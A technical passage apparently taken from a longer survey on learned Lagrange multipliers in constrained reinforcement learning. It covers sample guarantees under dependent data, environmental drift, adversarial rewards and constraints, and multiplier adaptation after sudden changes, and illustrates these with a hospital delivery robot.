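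The main drawback of fixed penalties is that they become harder to tune as the number of constraints grows. A single multiplier can be found by repeatedly halving its range, because the constrained cost moves in a known direction when the multiplier changes. With several multipliers, each cost also depends on the other multipliers. A grid of five values for each of three multipliers takes 125 training runs. The same grid for the radio network's 23 budgets would take about $10^{16}$ runs, while the learned multipliers settled within a single run of 70 episodes.

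## Where the guarantee relies on independent instances

The radio network's 23 multipliers settled during training on data that the agents' own actions produced. The sample guarantee of Le and colleagues requires independent instances from a fixed distribution that the learner's choices don't affect. An agent that learns by acting breaks this assumption even if nothing else in its environment changes.

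### From past instances to the next one

The proof for gradient ascent has two parts. The first compares the learner's multipliers $\lambda_t$ with any fixed vector $\lambda$ in the search box, on the instances that actually arrived:

$$\sum_{t=1}^N\big[u(\lambda,P_t)-u(\lambda_t,P_t)\big]\;\le\;2B\lambda_{\max}\,m\sqrt N .$$

This *regret bound* holds for every sequence of instances, including one that an opponent chooses to mislead the learner. It requires only that the dual value is concave and that its slope and the multipliers are bounded.

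But a regret bound covers only past instances, and a delivery company wants multipliers for tomorrow. Extending the bound to tomorrow's instance relies on the instances being independent. The learner computes $\lambda_t$ from $P_1,\dots,P_{t-1}$ alone, so $\lambda_t$ is independent of $P_t$, just as it is of tomorrow's instance. The expected value of $u(\lambda_t,P_t)$ therefore equals that of $U(\lambda_t)$. The instances must also share one distribution, so that the same function $U$ applies every day, including tomorrow.

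Without independence, low regret guarantees nothing about new instances. Agarwal and Duchi (2011) prove this in *The Generalization Ability of Online Algorithms for Dependent Data* with an example that carries over to multipliers. In the yes-or-no problem, suppose the cost $c$ is 0.2 or 0.8 equally often in the long run, but each day has a 99% chance of repeating the previous day's cost. A learner that sets each multiplier to the previous day's cost gets an average dual value of 0.247. No fixed multiplier gets more than 0.10 in the long run, so the learner's regret is far below zero. If the days were independent, regret this low would guarantee a value of 0.247 on a new day, but the average of this learner's multipliers, about 0.5, gets only 0.10.

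### A bound with a shift term

Le and colleagues leave shifts in the distribution as an open question. Their proof extends to such shifts with one extra term, although they don't state this result. Suppose the instances are still independent, but instance $t$ has its own expected dual value $U_t$, and the next instance has $U_{N+1}$. Let $\delta_t$ be the largest difference between $U_t$ and $U_{N+1}$ at any multipliers in the box, and let $\lambda^\star$ be the best multipliers for the next instance. Then

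$$\mathbb{E}\big[U_{N+1}(\lambda^\star)-U_{N+1}(\bar\lambda)\big]\;\le\;\frac{2B\lambda_{\max}\,m}{\sqrt N}+\frac2N\sum_{t=1}^N\delta_t .$$

Replacing $U_{N+1}$ by $U_t$ in the loss of $\lambda_t$ relative to $\lambda^\star$ changes the value at each of these two points by at most $\delta_t$, and so changes the loss by at most $2\delta_t$. The regret bound limits the average loss under the distributions $U_t$. By concavity, the bound then extends to the averaged multipliers $\bar\lambda$, as in the original proof.

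More data from the old distributions shrinks the first term but not the second. In the yes-or-no problem, suppose $c$ was 0.2 on three days in five in the past, and from tomorrow it will be 0.8 on three days in five. The learner will still choose the old best multiplier, 0.2, no matter how long the company has collected data. The expected dual value tomorrow is 0.10 with that multiplier and 0.16 with the new best one, 0.8. The shift term is $2\times0.12=0.24$, four times the actual loss of 0.06. The bound is loose because it counts the largest difference in the box twice.

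A similar term appears in *The Best of Many Worlds* (Balseiro, Lu and Mirrokni, 2020), which studies multipliers that price $m$ limited resources, such as advertising budgets, while requests arrive one at a time. When the $T$ requests are independent but come from different distributions, the reward lost compared with the best allocation in hindsight grows as $\sqrt T$ plus a multiple of the total distance between these distributions and their average. The paper also proves that every algorithm has a loss proportional to that distance in the worst case, so a better update rule can't remove this loss.

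### An average over environments

Even when instances are drawn independently from one distribution, the guarantee covers only the average across instances. Suppose a manufacturer sells a robot to two kinds of hospital in equal numbers. In each episode the robot either takes an action with a safety cost of 1 or does nothing, and its expected safety cost may be at most 0.5. The action's reward is 1 in the first kind of hospital and 2 in the second. The robot takes the action whenever the reward exceeds the shared multiplier.

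| Multiplier | Cost in first kind | Cost in second kind | Average cost | Expected dual value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.25 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 1.25 |

Because this problem maximises reward, the best multiplier has the lowest dual value. Every multiplier from 1 to 2 attains the minimum of 1.00, so a learner that returns 1.5 has no excess risk. The average cost is exactly 0.5, but every hospital of the second kind has a cost of 1 in every episode, twice its budget.

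This violation occurs because the shared multiplier keeps only the average cost over hospitals within budget, and all the cost falls where the action earns the most reward. Ties and duality gaps don't explain it, because at a multiplier of 1.5 the robot has a single best choice in each hospital and its average reward of 1 equals the dual value.

To keep each hospital within its own budget, the robot needs a multiplier of 1 in the first kind of hospital and 2 in the second, and it must choose evenly between the tied options. This lowers the average reward from 1 to 0.75. A robot that keeps updating its multiplier after delivery, as with state augmentation, can find the right multiplier for its own hospital. In a hospital of the second kind, a robot that starts from 1.5 with a step size of 0.1 overspends in 10 consecutive episodes before its multiplier reaches 2.

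### Correlated observations

An acting agent's observations aren't independent, because each state resembles the one before. Suppose a corridor is either busy or quiet and has a 1% chance of switching each minute. An average of 10,000 observations, one per minute, is then only about as precise as an average of 101 independent ones.

Agarwal and Duchi recover a guarantee for data of this kind, provided that the learner doesn't influence them. Their proof pairs $\lambda_t$ with an instance about $\tau$ steps later, when the process has nearly forgotten the data behind $\lambda_t$. The learner must also be *stable*, meaning that its multipliers change little over those $\tau$ steps. Gradient ascent with small steps is stable, while the learner that copied yesterday's cost is not. For the gradient ascent of Le and colleagues, their theorem gives an excess risk of at most

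$$2B\lambda_{\max}\,m\left[\frac{\tau}{\sqrt N}+\frac{2(\tau-1)}{N}+\beta(\tau)\right],$$

where $\beta(\tau)$ measures how much the distribution of an instance still depends on the data from $\tau$ steps earlier. For independent instances, $\tau=1$ and $\beta(1)=0$, which gives the original bound.

If instances ten days apart are almost independent, the main term is ten times as large as before, so the same accuracy takes a hundred times as many instances. Smaller steps reduce this number, because the multipliers then move less in ten days. With the best step size, the main term grows only by a factor of $\sqrt{2\tau-1}$, so 19 times as many instances are enough. For one constraint and an error of 0.1, that means about 7,600 days instead of 400. The term $\beta(\tau)$ doesn't shrink with $N$, but if it falls exponentially in $\tau$, a lag $\tau$ that grows as $\log N$ makes it negligible.

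Chatterjee, Mukherjee and Sethi (2024), in *Generalization Bounds for Dependent Data using Online-to-Batch Conversion*, drop the requirement that the learner itself be stable. Their bounds apply to any method that trains on the whole sample at once and match the bounds for independent data up to a term that depends on how quickly the dependence between observations weakens as the time between them grows.

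For weekly or seasonal patterns, Balseiro and colleagues prove that the total loss grows as $\sqrt{qT}$ when the pattern repeats every $q$ requests and different cycles are independent. With one request a day and a weekly pattern, reaching the same average error takes seven times as many days as it would with independent requests. If the designer sets the step size without knowing about the pattern, the bound becomes $q\sqrt T$, and the factor rises to 49.

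### Data that depend on the policy

A robot's data also depend on its own policy, which changes during training. A robot that has just learned to avoid a noisy ward may still be in that ward because its old policy led it there. Its next few costs then count against the new policy, so the multiplier rises even though the new policy is already quiet enough. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Adaptive Data* (2024) notes that most earlier theory covers only independent data, or correlated data that the learner doesn't influence. It gives conditions under which a learner can update its policy after every sample and still learn at a nearly optimal rate.

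One remedy is to restart from the starting state before each multiplier update. Mondal and Aggarwal then run the current policy, stopping with probability $1-\gamma$ after each step. The run reaches step $t$ with probability $\gamma^t$, so the expected undiscounted sum of its costs equals the discounted cost $J_c(\pi)$. With $\gamma=0.99$, a run takes 100 steps on average. Each estimate of the policy's gradient needs two more runs, the second of which starts again from the state where the first ended. Restoring that state is easy in a simulator but impossible in a hospital, where patients and staff can't be put back where they were. With restarts, the number of samples grows only as $1/\varepsilon^2$ for an error of $\varepsilon$, the same power as in the lower bound.

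Zeng and colleagues' agent learns from one unbroken trajectory, without restarts. It updates its critic, policy and multipliers after every step, with larger updates for the critic so that it can keep up with the changing policy. Over $K$ steps, the critic's step size is proportional to $K^{-1/2}$, while those of the policy and the multipliers are proportional to $K^{-5/6}$. For a million steps and constants of proportionality of 1, these are 0.001 and 0.00001. To keep trying every action, the agent also has to act at random with a probability proportional to $K^{-1/6}$, or 10% in this case, which would itself be dangerous in a hospital.

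Zeng and colleagues bound the lost reward and the violation by a multiple of

$$\frac{m^2\log K}{K^{1/6}} .$$

Ignoring constants and logarithms, reaching an error of 0.01 with one constraint takes $10^{12}$ steps. A comparable method with exact gradients has an error of order $K^{-1/2}$ after $K$ updates, so it reaches the same error in 10,000 updates. Because of the factor $m^2$, doubling the number of constraints multiplies the required number of steps by $2^{12}=4{,}096$. These step counts are only upper bounds for one method.

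### Costs measured on a partly trained policy

Le and colleagues solve the relaxed problem exactly before each multiplier update, whereas a reinforcement learning agent usually has only a partly trained policy. If each policy's score is within $e$ of the best score at the current multipliers, the regret argument still holds, with $e$ added to the average error. Balseiro and colleagues also find that errors in solving the relaxed problem add to the regret bound. Collecting more data doesn't remove this error unless the policy also improves.

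A small shortfall in the score can accompany a much larger error in the constrained quantity. The robot whose $x$ trips a night earn $10x-x^2/2$ has a noise budget of 6 trips. At the right multiplier, 4, six trips score 42.0 and seven score 41.5. A policy that makes seven trips is within about 1% of the best score but 17% over budget, so the update raises a multiplier that was already correct.

Slower multiplier updates give the policy time to adjust. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) calls such methods two-time-scale, including those that run an inner loop before each outer update. But the policy doesn't have to be optimal at every update. In *Global Convergence for Average Reward Constrained MDPs with Primal-Dual Actor Critic Algorithm*, Xu, Ganesh and colleagues (2025) require only that, on average over training, the policies' scores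 at the current multipliers are close to those of the best feasible policy. The resulting guarantee also covers only the average over training.

The agent learns from one trajectory, with an inner loop that estimates values and gradients before each joint update of the policy and the multiplier. Most of these estimates use only a few steps, and an occasional long run corrects their bias. The length of the inner loop depends on the mixing time, which is how long it takes before the starting state has little effect on the current state. If the mixing time is known, both the lost reward and the violation shrink as $1/\sqrt T$ over $T$ steps, compared with $1/T^{1/5}$ for the best earlier method for general policies.

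Environments that mix slowly need many samples despite this rate. The inner loop's length $H$ is about the square of the mixing time, so a mixing time of 100 steps leaves only about 100 multiplier updates in a million steps. With the paper's step sizes, one term in the error bound is a constant times $H/\sqrt T$. Reducing $H/\sqrt T$ to 0.1 at this mixing time would take ten billion steps, and doubling the mixing time would multiply that number by 16.

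An agent that doesn't know the mixing time can choose a small number $\epsilon$ and let the inner loop grow as $T^\epsilon$. The error then shrinks as $1/T^{0.5-\epsilon}$, but only once $T$ exceeds the mixing time raised to the power $2/\epsilon$. For a mixing time of 100, ignoring constants, this threshold is $10^{40}$ steps at $\epsilon=0.1$ and $10^{16}$ at $\epsilon=0.25$. Xu and colleagues list an earlier method that reaches $1/\sqrt T$ with no violation and without knowing the mixing time, but it learns a model of the environment and works only when there are few enough states to enumerate.

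Two further errors remain however long the agent trains, because the critic and the policy network can only approximate values and policies. The bound includes the square roots of these errors, so a mean squared error of 0.0001 in the critic can add an error of order 0.01 to both the reward and the constraint violation.

### Actions that change later situations

A CMDP allows actions to affect what happens next, as long as the state includes everything they change. But to learn from one trajectory, the agent must also be able to recover from every action. Zeng and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both assume that the agent keeps returning to every state under every policy. A robot that can fall down a staircase and stay at the bottom violates this assumption. Its trajectory contains at most one fall, and all later data come from the bottom. Mondal and Aggarwal's restarts avoid this problem,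 but outside a simulator someone has to retrieve or replace the robot after each fall.

Other effects last beyond an episode and don't appear in the state. Suppose the hospital staff order more parcels when the robot delivers more. The reward for $x$ trips is $ax-x^2/2$, so at multiplier $\lambda$ the robot makes $a-\lambda$ trips. Demand $a$ gradually adjusts to $7+x/2$, so it was 10 while the robot made six trips a night. The hospital now raises the noise budget from 6 to 8. Based on the old data, lowering the multiplier from 4 to 2 should give eight trips. But once demand has adjusted, the robot makes ten trips and exceeds the new budget, which it would meet with a multiplier of 3.

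A robot that keeps updating its multiplier with a small enough step will reach 3, because it reacts to the costs it actually incurs. But it still treats demand as given, so it may miss a policy that would earn more by influencing demand. Yan and Cao (2023), in *Zero-Regret Performative Prediction Under Inequality Constraints*, study learners that must account for their own effect on future data. For *location families*, where the data shift linearly with the decision but their distribution keeps its shape, their method estimates this effect while it updates the multipliers. Regret and constraint violation both grow as $\sqrt T$ over $T$ rounds, and the method uses $2T+\sqrt T$ samples, or 20,100 for 10,000 rounds.

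## Environments that change during or after training

In the last example, demand grew because the robot delivered more parcels. Hospitals also change for reasons unrelated to the robot, such as wards filling up in winter, builders closing a corridor, or a new manager wanting quieter nights. The guarantees that learned multipliers can still provide depend on how the environment changes. Slow drift leaves a small permanent error. If only the rewards change, even arbitrarily, multipliers can still keep the long-run average cost within budget. If the constraints can also change arbitrarily, no method can both satisfy them on average and always earn as much reward as the best fixed policy chosen in hindsight.

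### Slow drift and memory length

In a drifting environment, old instances come from outdated distributions, but using only a few recent ones gives noisy estimates. Le and colleagues don't study drift or state a best memory length, but one follows from the earlier bound with a shift term.

Suppose the expected dual value changes by at most $\delta$ per constraint from one instance to the next, at any multipliers. With $m$ constraints, an instance from $j$ steps ago then differs from the next one by at most $m\delta j$. If gradient ascent uses only the latest $n$ instances, its excess risk is at most

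$$m\left[\frac{2B\lambda_{\max}}{\sqrt n}+\delta\,(n+1)\right].$$

The noise term falls as $n$ grows, and the drift term rises. Their sum is smallest when $n$ is about $(B\lambda_{\max}/\delta)^{2/3}$, and the error per constraint is then about $3(B\lambda_{\max})^{2/3}\delta^{1/3}$. With $B=\lambda_{\max}=1$ and $\delta=0.001$, the best memory is about 100 instances, and the error is of order 0.1 per constraint, or 0.3 with the constants included:

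| Instances remembered | Noise term | Drift term | Bound per constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 400 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 1,600 | 0.05 | 1.60 | 1.65 |

Collecting data for longer doesn't improve this bound, because the additional instances are too old to help. Halving the error requires the drift to be eight times slower.

The best memory length doesn't depend on the number of constraints, since both error terms grow in proportion to $m$. But a fixed limit on the total error becomes much harder to meet as $m$ grows. With ten times as many constraints, a learner in a stable environment needs a hundred times as many instances. In a drifting environment, the drift must be a thousand times slower, and the learner usually can't control its speed.

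### Decision processes that drift

Ding and Lavaei (2022), in *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints*, found a similar rate for an agent whose rewards, costs and transition probabilities may all change between episodes. The agent periodically discards its estimates and starts again. Ding and Lavaei compare its reward with that of the best policy for each episode, and call the difference *dynamic regret*. *Bandits in Flux* (2026) notes that worst-case bounds on dynamic regret are unattainable without further assumptions. Ding and Lavaei therefore assume that the agent knows a limit $V$ on the total change over $K$ episodes.

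This total includes changes in the best policy, which can be large even when the environment hardly changes. If two routes earn almost the same reward, a tiny change in one can make the robot's best policy switch routes.

With finitely many states and a known Slater margin $\zeta$ in every episode, the dynamic regret and the soft violation over $K$ episodes are both of order $K^{2/3}V^{1/3}/\zeta$, where $V$ is the total change in the environment and factors depending on the numbers of states, actions and steps are ignored. The average per episode is $(V/K)^{1/3}/\zeta$. If the environment drifts steadily by $\delta$ per episode, then $V=\delta K$ and the average is $\delta^{1/3}/\zeta$, the same power of $\delta$ as for the problem instances.

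Ding and Lavaei also cover agents that don't know a margin but do know how much the costs and transitions change between restarts. In this case, the bound on violation is of order $K^{3/4}V^{1/3}$ at best. It grows more slowly than $K$ only if $V$ grows more slowly than $K^{3/4}$, so it gives no guarantee under a steady drift, where $V$ grows in proportion to $K$.

An agent rarely knows in advance how much its environment will change. *Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs* (2023) gives an algorithm that tries several guesses of this amount and learns which one works best. The paper bounds the soft violation by a term of order $K^{1/3}$ minus a term of order $K^{8/9}$, so the violation is zero once $K$ is large enough.

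Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints*, bound the hard violation, in which good episodes don't cancel bad ones. They measure change by the *corruption* $C$, the distance of each episode from one fixed set of average rewards and costs, summed over all episodes. Both the lost reward and the hard violation over $K$ episodes are of order $\sqrt K+C$. If the agent doesn't know $C$, it runs several copies of the algorithm with different guesses of $C$ and learns which copy to follow.

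Corruption and variation treat the same events very differently. Suppose a cost changes by 1 during 10,000 nights, either on 50 isolated nights or permanently from the middle onwards. The last two columns give the resulting bounds per night, ignoring constants and changes in the best policy:

| Change | Variation $V$ | Corruption $C$ | $(V/K)^{1/3}$ | $(\sqrt K+C)/K$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 isolated nights | 100 | 50 | 0.22 | 0.015 |
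| Permanent, after 5,000 nights | 1 | 5,000 | 0.05 | 0.51 |

The corruption bound suits brief disturbances, and the variation bound suits lasting changes. The two bounds aren't fully comparable, because Stradi and colleagues compare the agent with a single fixed policy and use the stricter measure of violation.

### Avoiding violations during slow change

With an ordinary multiplier, a policy can violate a constraint for as long as the drift lasts, because the multiplier rises only when the cost is over budget. Suppose the robot that makes $10-\lambda$ trips a night, each producing one unit of noise, has a noise budget that starts at 6 units and falls by 0.1 every night. To keep up, the multiplier has to rise by 0.1 every night, which at a step size of 0.1 requires the noise to be 1 unit over budget. The robot's excess therefore climbs towards one trip a night and stays there until the budget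 stops falling.

Hamoud, Usmanova and Levy (2025), in *Safety in the Face of Adversity*, avoid this delay with a safety margin. If the constraint can change by at most $\delta$ between rounds, a decision that met the previous constraint with $\delta$ to spare also meets the current one. The learner therefore treats its budget as $\delta$ lower than it is, so the multiplier rises when the cost enters this margin, before any real violation.

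The update needs two step sizes. It needs a large step when the cost is inside the margin, because the multiplier has to rise enough to bring the cost out at once. When the cost is below the margin, the multiplier may fall, but a large step could take it too low. Hamoud and colleagues prove that no single step size satisfies both of their conditions.

In the example, the margin is 0.1. The conditions require a step of at most 1 when lowering the multiplier and at least 2 when raising it. Starting from 5.9 trips with a budget of 6, the robot alternates between using its budget exactly and staying 0.1 below it, even though the budget falls every night.

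Under the paper's assumptions, this method never violates the constraint. The learner must start from a decision known to be safe, some decision must satisfy each round's constraint by a fixed margin, and the learner must be given the whole loss and constraint functions after every round. The functions must also be smooth and convex, and the main result requires the loss to be strongly convex, meaning it curves upward everywhere by at least a fixed amount.

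If the loss and the constraint change by a total of $V$ over $T$ rounds, the dynamic regret is then of order $\sqrt{VT}$. Ignoring constants, a change of 0.001 per round gives an average regret of about 0.03 per round. For losses that are convex but not strongly convex, the same method's regret grows as $V^{1/7}T^{6/7}$, which raises the average to about 0.37. A slower method that solves the full constrained problem in every round has a regret of order $V^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, or 0.1 per round.

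The theorem covers one constraint in a problem without states. A robot in a CMDP observes costs only where it goes, and its actions affect its later states, so the result doesn't transfer directly. The theorem also depends entirely on the limit $\delta$, so a margin sized for gradual change is too small if a corridor suddenly becomes a quiet zone.

### Arbitrary changes in the rewards

Some guarantees hold for every possible sequence of changes to the environment, including one that an opponent would choose. Researchers call such changes *adversarial*, even when there is no actual opponent.

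*Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Algorithm for Learning Linear Mixture CMDPs with Adversarial Rewards* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) lets the reward function change arbitrarily from episode to episode while one known constraint stays fixed. The agent sees the complete reward function after each episode but doesn't know the transition probabilities, which are a linear combination of $d$ known features. Some policy must satisfy the constraint by a margin $\zeta$, which the agent need not know.

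The constraint is fixed, so a policy that satisfies it will continue to do so. But the best multiplier changes with the rewards, because it equals the extra reward from one more unit of budget. The usual proofs rely on strong duality for one fixed reward function, so they no longer apply. Yu and colleagues shrink the multiplier slightly at every update before adding the excess cost, as in the regularised updates for a single final policy. This stops the multiplier from growing without limit, so the algorithm doesn't need a cap based on the margin.

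Over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, the soft violation and the reward lost relative to the best fixed feasible policy are both of order $\sqrt{d^2H^3K}$. For the lost reward, this matches the lower bound for problems without constraints, up to logarithmic factors. The result applies when $d$ is at least of order $H^{7/2}/\zeta^2$, or about 3,200 features when $H=10$ and $\zeta=1$. With that many features, and ignoring constants, reducing the average lost reward to 1 point per episode out of a possible 10 would take ten billion episodes.

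*Primal-Dual Policy Optimization for Linear CMDPs with Adversarial Losses* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) proved bounds of order $K^{3/4}$ over $K$ episodes for a different linear model, in which costs are random draws from a fixed distribution. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* improved the rate to $\sqrt K$ with an algorithm that stays efficient when there are very many states. For a million episodes, ignoring constants, the bound falls from about 32,000 to 1,000.

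### Why arbitrary constraints are harder

When the costs can change arbitrarily too, an agent can't always both stay within an average budget and match the best policy in hindsight. *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints* (Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu, 2009) proves this with a game that has two actions and two kinds of round.

In hospital terms, the robot decides each night whether to deliver a parcel, without knowing whether the patients will be asleep. Delivering earns 1 point. Waiting earns nothing if the patients are awake and loses 1 point if they are asleep, because the parcels are urgent on those nights. A delivery makes 2 units of disturbing noise if the patients are asleep and none otherwise. The noise budget is an average of 1 unit a night.

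An opponent can exploit the robot's inability to predict the future. It first presents nights when the patients are asleep, until the share of nights with a delivery falls to three quarters. It then presents the same number of nights when the patients are awake.

If the share of nights with deliveries never falls to three quarters, the robot makes at least 1.5 units of noise a night and exceeds its budget. Suppose the share reaches three quarters after 100 nights, with 75 deliveries and 25 nights of waiting. The robot has then earned 50 points and can earn at most 100 more over the next 100 nights. Delivering on all 200 nights would have earned 200 points and made an average of exactly 1 unit of noise a night. Waiting was the wrong choice because conditions later became quieter, which the robot could not have predicted.

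The opponent can repeat this cycle forever. Mannor and colleagues prove that the average reward of any strategy that meets the budget then repeatedly falls to 7/8 or less, at times when the best fixed policy in hindsight would have averaged 1. The proof covers every such strategy, so no multiplier update can meet the budget and avoid this loss.

They also determine the highest reward that a strategy can guarantee in games with one constraint. In this game, it is $1-q$ if the patients are asleep on a share $q$ of nights. When the patients are asleep on half the nights, three benchmarks are:

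| Benchmark | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Best fixed policy that meets the budget on average, chosen in hindsight | 1.00 |
| Highest reward that any strategy can guarantee | 0.50 |
| Best fixed policy that meets the budget in expectation every night | 0.25 |

The policy in the last row delivers with probability 1/2. This keeps its expected noise at 1 unit on the nights when patients are asleep, but gives up half the harmless deliveries on the other nights.

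### Weaker goals for changing constraints

Later work avoids the impossibility by comparing the agent with a less demanding benchmark, such as the best fixed policy that satisfies the constraints in every episode (last row of the table). Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimistic Algorithm for online CMDPS with Anytime Adversarial Constraints*, prove that both the reward lost relative to this benchmark and the hard violation grow only as $\sqrt K$. They don't assume a Slater margin, but they do assume that some policy satisfies every episode's constraint. They also assume that the agent sees the full cost function after each episode and that the rewards come from a fixed distribution.

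Their multiplier never falls, because it adds up every amount by which the cost exceeds the budget. The penalty rises exponentially with this total. Like the exact penalties described earlier, it applies only to costs over the budget, so the agent can still use its whole budget after the multiplier has become very large.

Another option is to accept a fraction of the reward of the best policy in hindsight. Suppose no policy can exceed a budget by more than $H$ in an episode, and one cautious policy stays at least $\rho$ below every budget in every episode. An agent that uses the best policy with probability $\rho/(\rho+H)$ and the cautious one otherwise has an expected excess of at most

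$$\frac{\rho}{\rho+H}\,H-\frac{H}{\rho+H}\,\rho=0$$

in every episode. If rewards are never negative, it earns at least the fraction $\rho/(\rho+H)$ of the best policy's reward. With $H=10$ and $\rho=5$, this is one third.

*A Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Long-Term Constraints* (2023) gave the first guarantee of this kind for CMDPs, and stronger guarantees when the constraints come from a fixed distribution. Its agent had to see the rewards and costs of all states and actions after each episode. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Policy Optimization for CMDPs with Bandit Feedback* (Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues, 2024) needs only the rewards and costs that the agent encounters. Its agent uses the standard multiplier update and doesn't have to know $\rho$. The agent earns a reward of the order of this fraction, while the soft violation over $T$ episodes grows as $\sqrt T$. The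 reward lost relative to a policy that satisfies the constraints in every episode also grows as $\sqrt T$.

The number of constraints matters more here than these rates suggest. The proof bounds the sum of the multipliers by $\Lambda=112\,mH^2/\rho^2$, and the bound on violation is proportional to $\Lambda$. It also requires

$$T\;\ge\;(112\,m)^4\Big(\frac H\rho\Big)^8 .$$

For one constraint with $H=10$ and $\rho=5$, this is about 40 billion episodes, and for ten constraints it is ten thousand times as many. Stradi and colleagues also bound the violation and the reward lost relative to the policy that is safe in every episode when there are fewer episodes, but both bounds then grow as $T^{3/4}$. These episode counts are sufficient for the proof, so the method may work with far fewer.

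Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues (2025) use no multipliers in *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints*. Their agent estimates the costs and chooses directly among visit frequencies that seem to satisfy the constraints. Each cost estimate is a plain average of past observations as long as the total violation stays below a threshold that grows as $\sqrt t$ over $t$ episodes. Once the violation exceeds the threshold, the agent gives recent observations more weight. After 100 visits to a state, for instance, the newest observation could have a weight of 10% instead of 1%.

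With this method, the soft violation grows as $\sqrt T$ under arbitrary constraints, even without a Slater margin. The method guarantees a fraction $\rho/(1+\rho)$ of the best reward achievable without any constraints, where $\rho$ is now the margin in the worst state and action that the cautious policy uses. A margin of 0.5 again gives one third, this time of that unconstrained reward. Apart from the proofs, the evidence comes from synthetic experiments.

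### A sudden change after training

These methods all keep learning, whereas many agents stop when training ends. Suppose the robot again makes $a-\lambda$ trips a night, where the demand $a$ now depends only on how many parcels are waiting. Because the robot observes $a$, it responds to demand even if its policy and multiplier no longer change. The robot was trained at a demand of 10, with a noise budget of 6 units and a multiplier of 4. After the robot is delivered, demand jumps to 14, which requires a multiplier of 8.

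With a frozen multiplier, the robot now makes ten trips a night and exceeds its budget by 4 units every night. If the multiplier keeps updating, as in state augmentation, it eventually reaches 8, but the robot exceeds the budget along the way. As before, the total excess is the rise in the multiplier divided by the step size, which is $4/0.1=40$ units for a step size of 0.1. The excess is 4.0 on the first night, 3.6 on the second and 3.2 on the third, and it stays above half a unit for 20 nights.

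Larger steps shorten this period but make the robot less steady under normal conditions. The last column below shows how much the multiplier fluctuates in a stable environment, assuming random events typically change the measured noise by 2 units a night.

| Step size | Nights more than 0.5 over budget | Total excess | Typical fluctuation of the multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 207 | 400 | 0.14 |
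| 0.1 | 20 | 40 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 8 | 1.15 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.00 |

Since changing the multiplier by one unit changes the number of trips by one, the largest step makes the robot's nightly trips fluctuate by about two even when demand is constant. That step also can't prevent the excess of 4 units on the first night, because no observation has yet caused the multiplier to rise.

Noise and delays in the cost estimates add to the problem. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that adding a quadratic term to the multiplier's objective smooths the multiplier's response but leaves the penalty at zero until the mean cost exceeds the budget, so the penalty can lag behind changes in the policy when cost estimates arrive late. The paper proposes a continuous response whose sensitivity also depends on how much the cost varies between runs.

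The alternative is to train for a set of possible environments. If the designer expects demands between 10 and 14, a fixed multiplier of 8 keeps the robot within its budget in all of them. But at the original demand of 10, this multiplier makes the robot as overcautious as before and cuts the nightly reward from 42 points to 18. The next table compares the responses over the 50 nights after a jump in demand. The method in the last row updates the multiplier with the same step size of 0.1 but never lets it fall below 8.

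| Response | Reward per night before the jump | Total excess if demand rises to 14 | Total excess if demand rises to 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen at 4 | 42 | 200 | 300 |
| Updated from 4 | 42 | 40 | 60 |
| Frozen at 8 | 18 | 0 | 100 |
| Updated, with a minimum of 8 | 18 | 0 | 20 |

Robust training prevents violations only for changes the designer anticipated. At a demand of 16, the robot with a frozen multiplier of 8 exceeds its budget every night, and its total excess over 50 nights is larger than that of the robot that starts at 4 and updates. A robot that updates its multiplier but keeps it above a cautious minimum has the lowest excess in both cases, but it earns lower rewards before the jump.

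Much of that lost reward comes from using one multiplier for all levels of demand. A robot that stopped after six trips would stay within the budget at every level of demand and lose no reward, but this works only because the noise of each trip is known exactly. In more complex environments, robust training has to find a policy that adapts to what it observes, and multipliers may leave a duality gap.

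If the robot can recognise a change before it causes costs, it can also adjust its multiplier in advance. In the example, the right multiplier is always $a-6$, so a robot that had learned this rule could raise its multiplier to 8 as soon as it saw the additional parcels. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026) describes a similar method, which adjusts constraints using estimates of the current and future context.

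*Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts when the agent will no longer be able to adapt safely in time. It uses this prediction to keep the agent away from risky states and to make the action override stricter. Both methods depend on the quality of their predictions, so the agent must still learn from violations when a change comes without warning.

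### Starting multipliers for new tasks

Moving a robot to another hospital is also a sudden change, but experience from earlier hospitals can provide a better starting multiplier. Suppose five hospitals have demands of 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14, so the right multipliers are 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. With a step size of 0.1, the robot's total excess in a new hospital is ten times the amount by which its starting multiplier is too low.

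| Starting multiplier | Average total excess | Hospitals with any excess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 5 of 5 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 of 5 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

The mean multiplier, 6, is the best warm start for an integer program, where errors in either direction slow the solver. In safe reinforcement learning, a multiplier that starts too low causes violations, while one that starts too high only loses reward until it falls. Starting at 8 in the hospital with a demand of 10 loses about 202 points of reward in total, roughly what five normal nights earn. A designer who wants to prevent violations should therefore start near the highest multiplier from earlier hospitals rather than near the mean.

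This protection lasts only as long as new hospitals resemble the old ones. At a hospital with a demand of 16, the required multiplier is 10, and a robot whose multiplier starts at 8 still has a total excess of 20 units.

Sometimes a system also has to keep performing well on old tasks while it learns new ones. *Primal Dual Continual Learning* (Elenter, Javidi and colleagues, 2023) treats this as a constrained problem for models that classify images, speech and medical data. The model minimises its error on the newest task, subject to a limit on its error for each earlier task. Each earlier task adds one constraint and one multiplier, so training on the tenth task involves nine multipliers.

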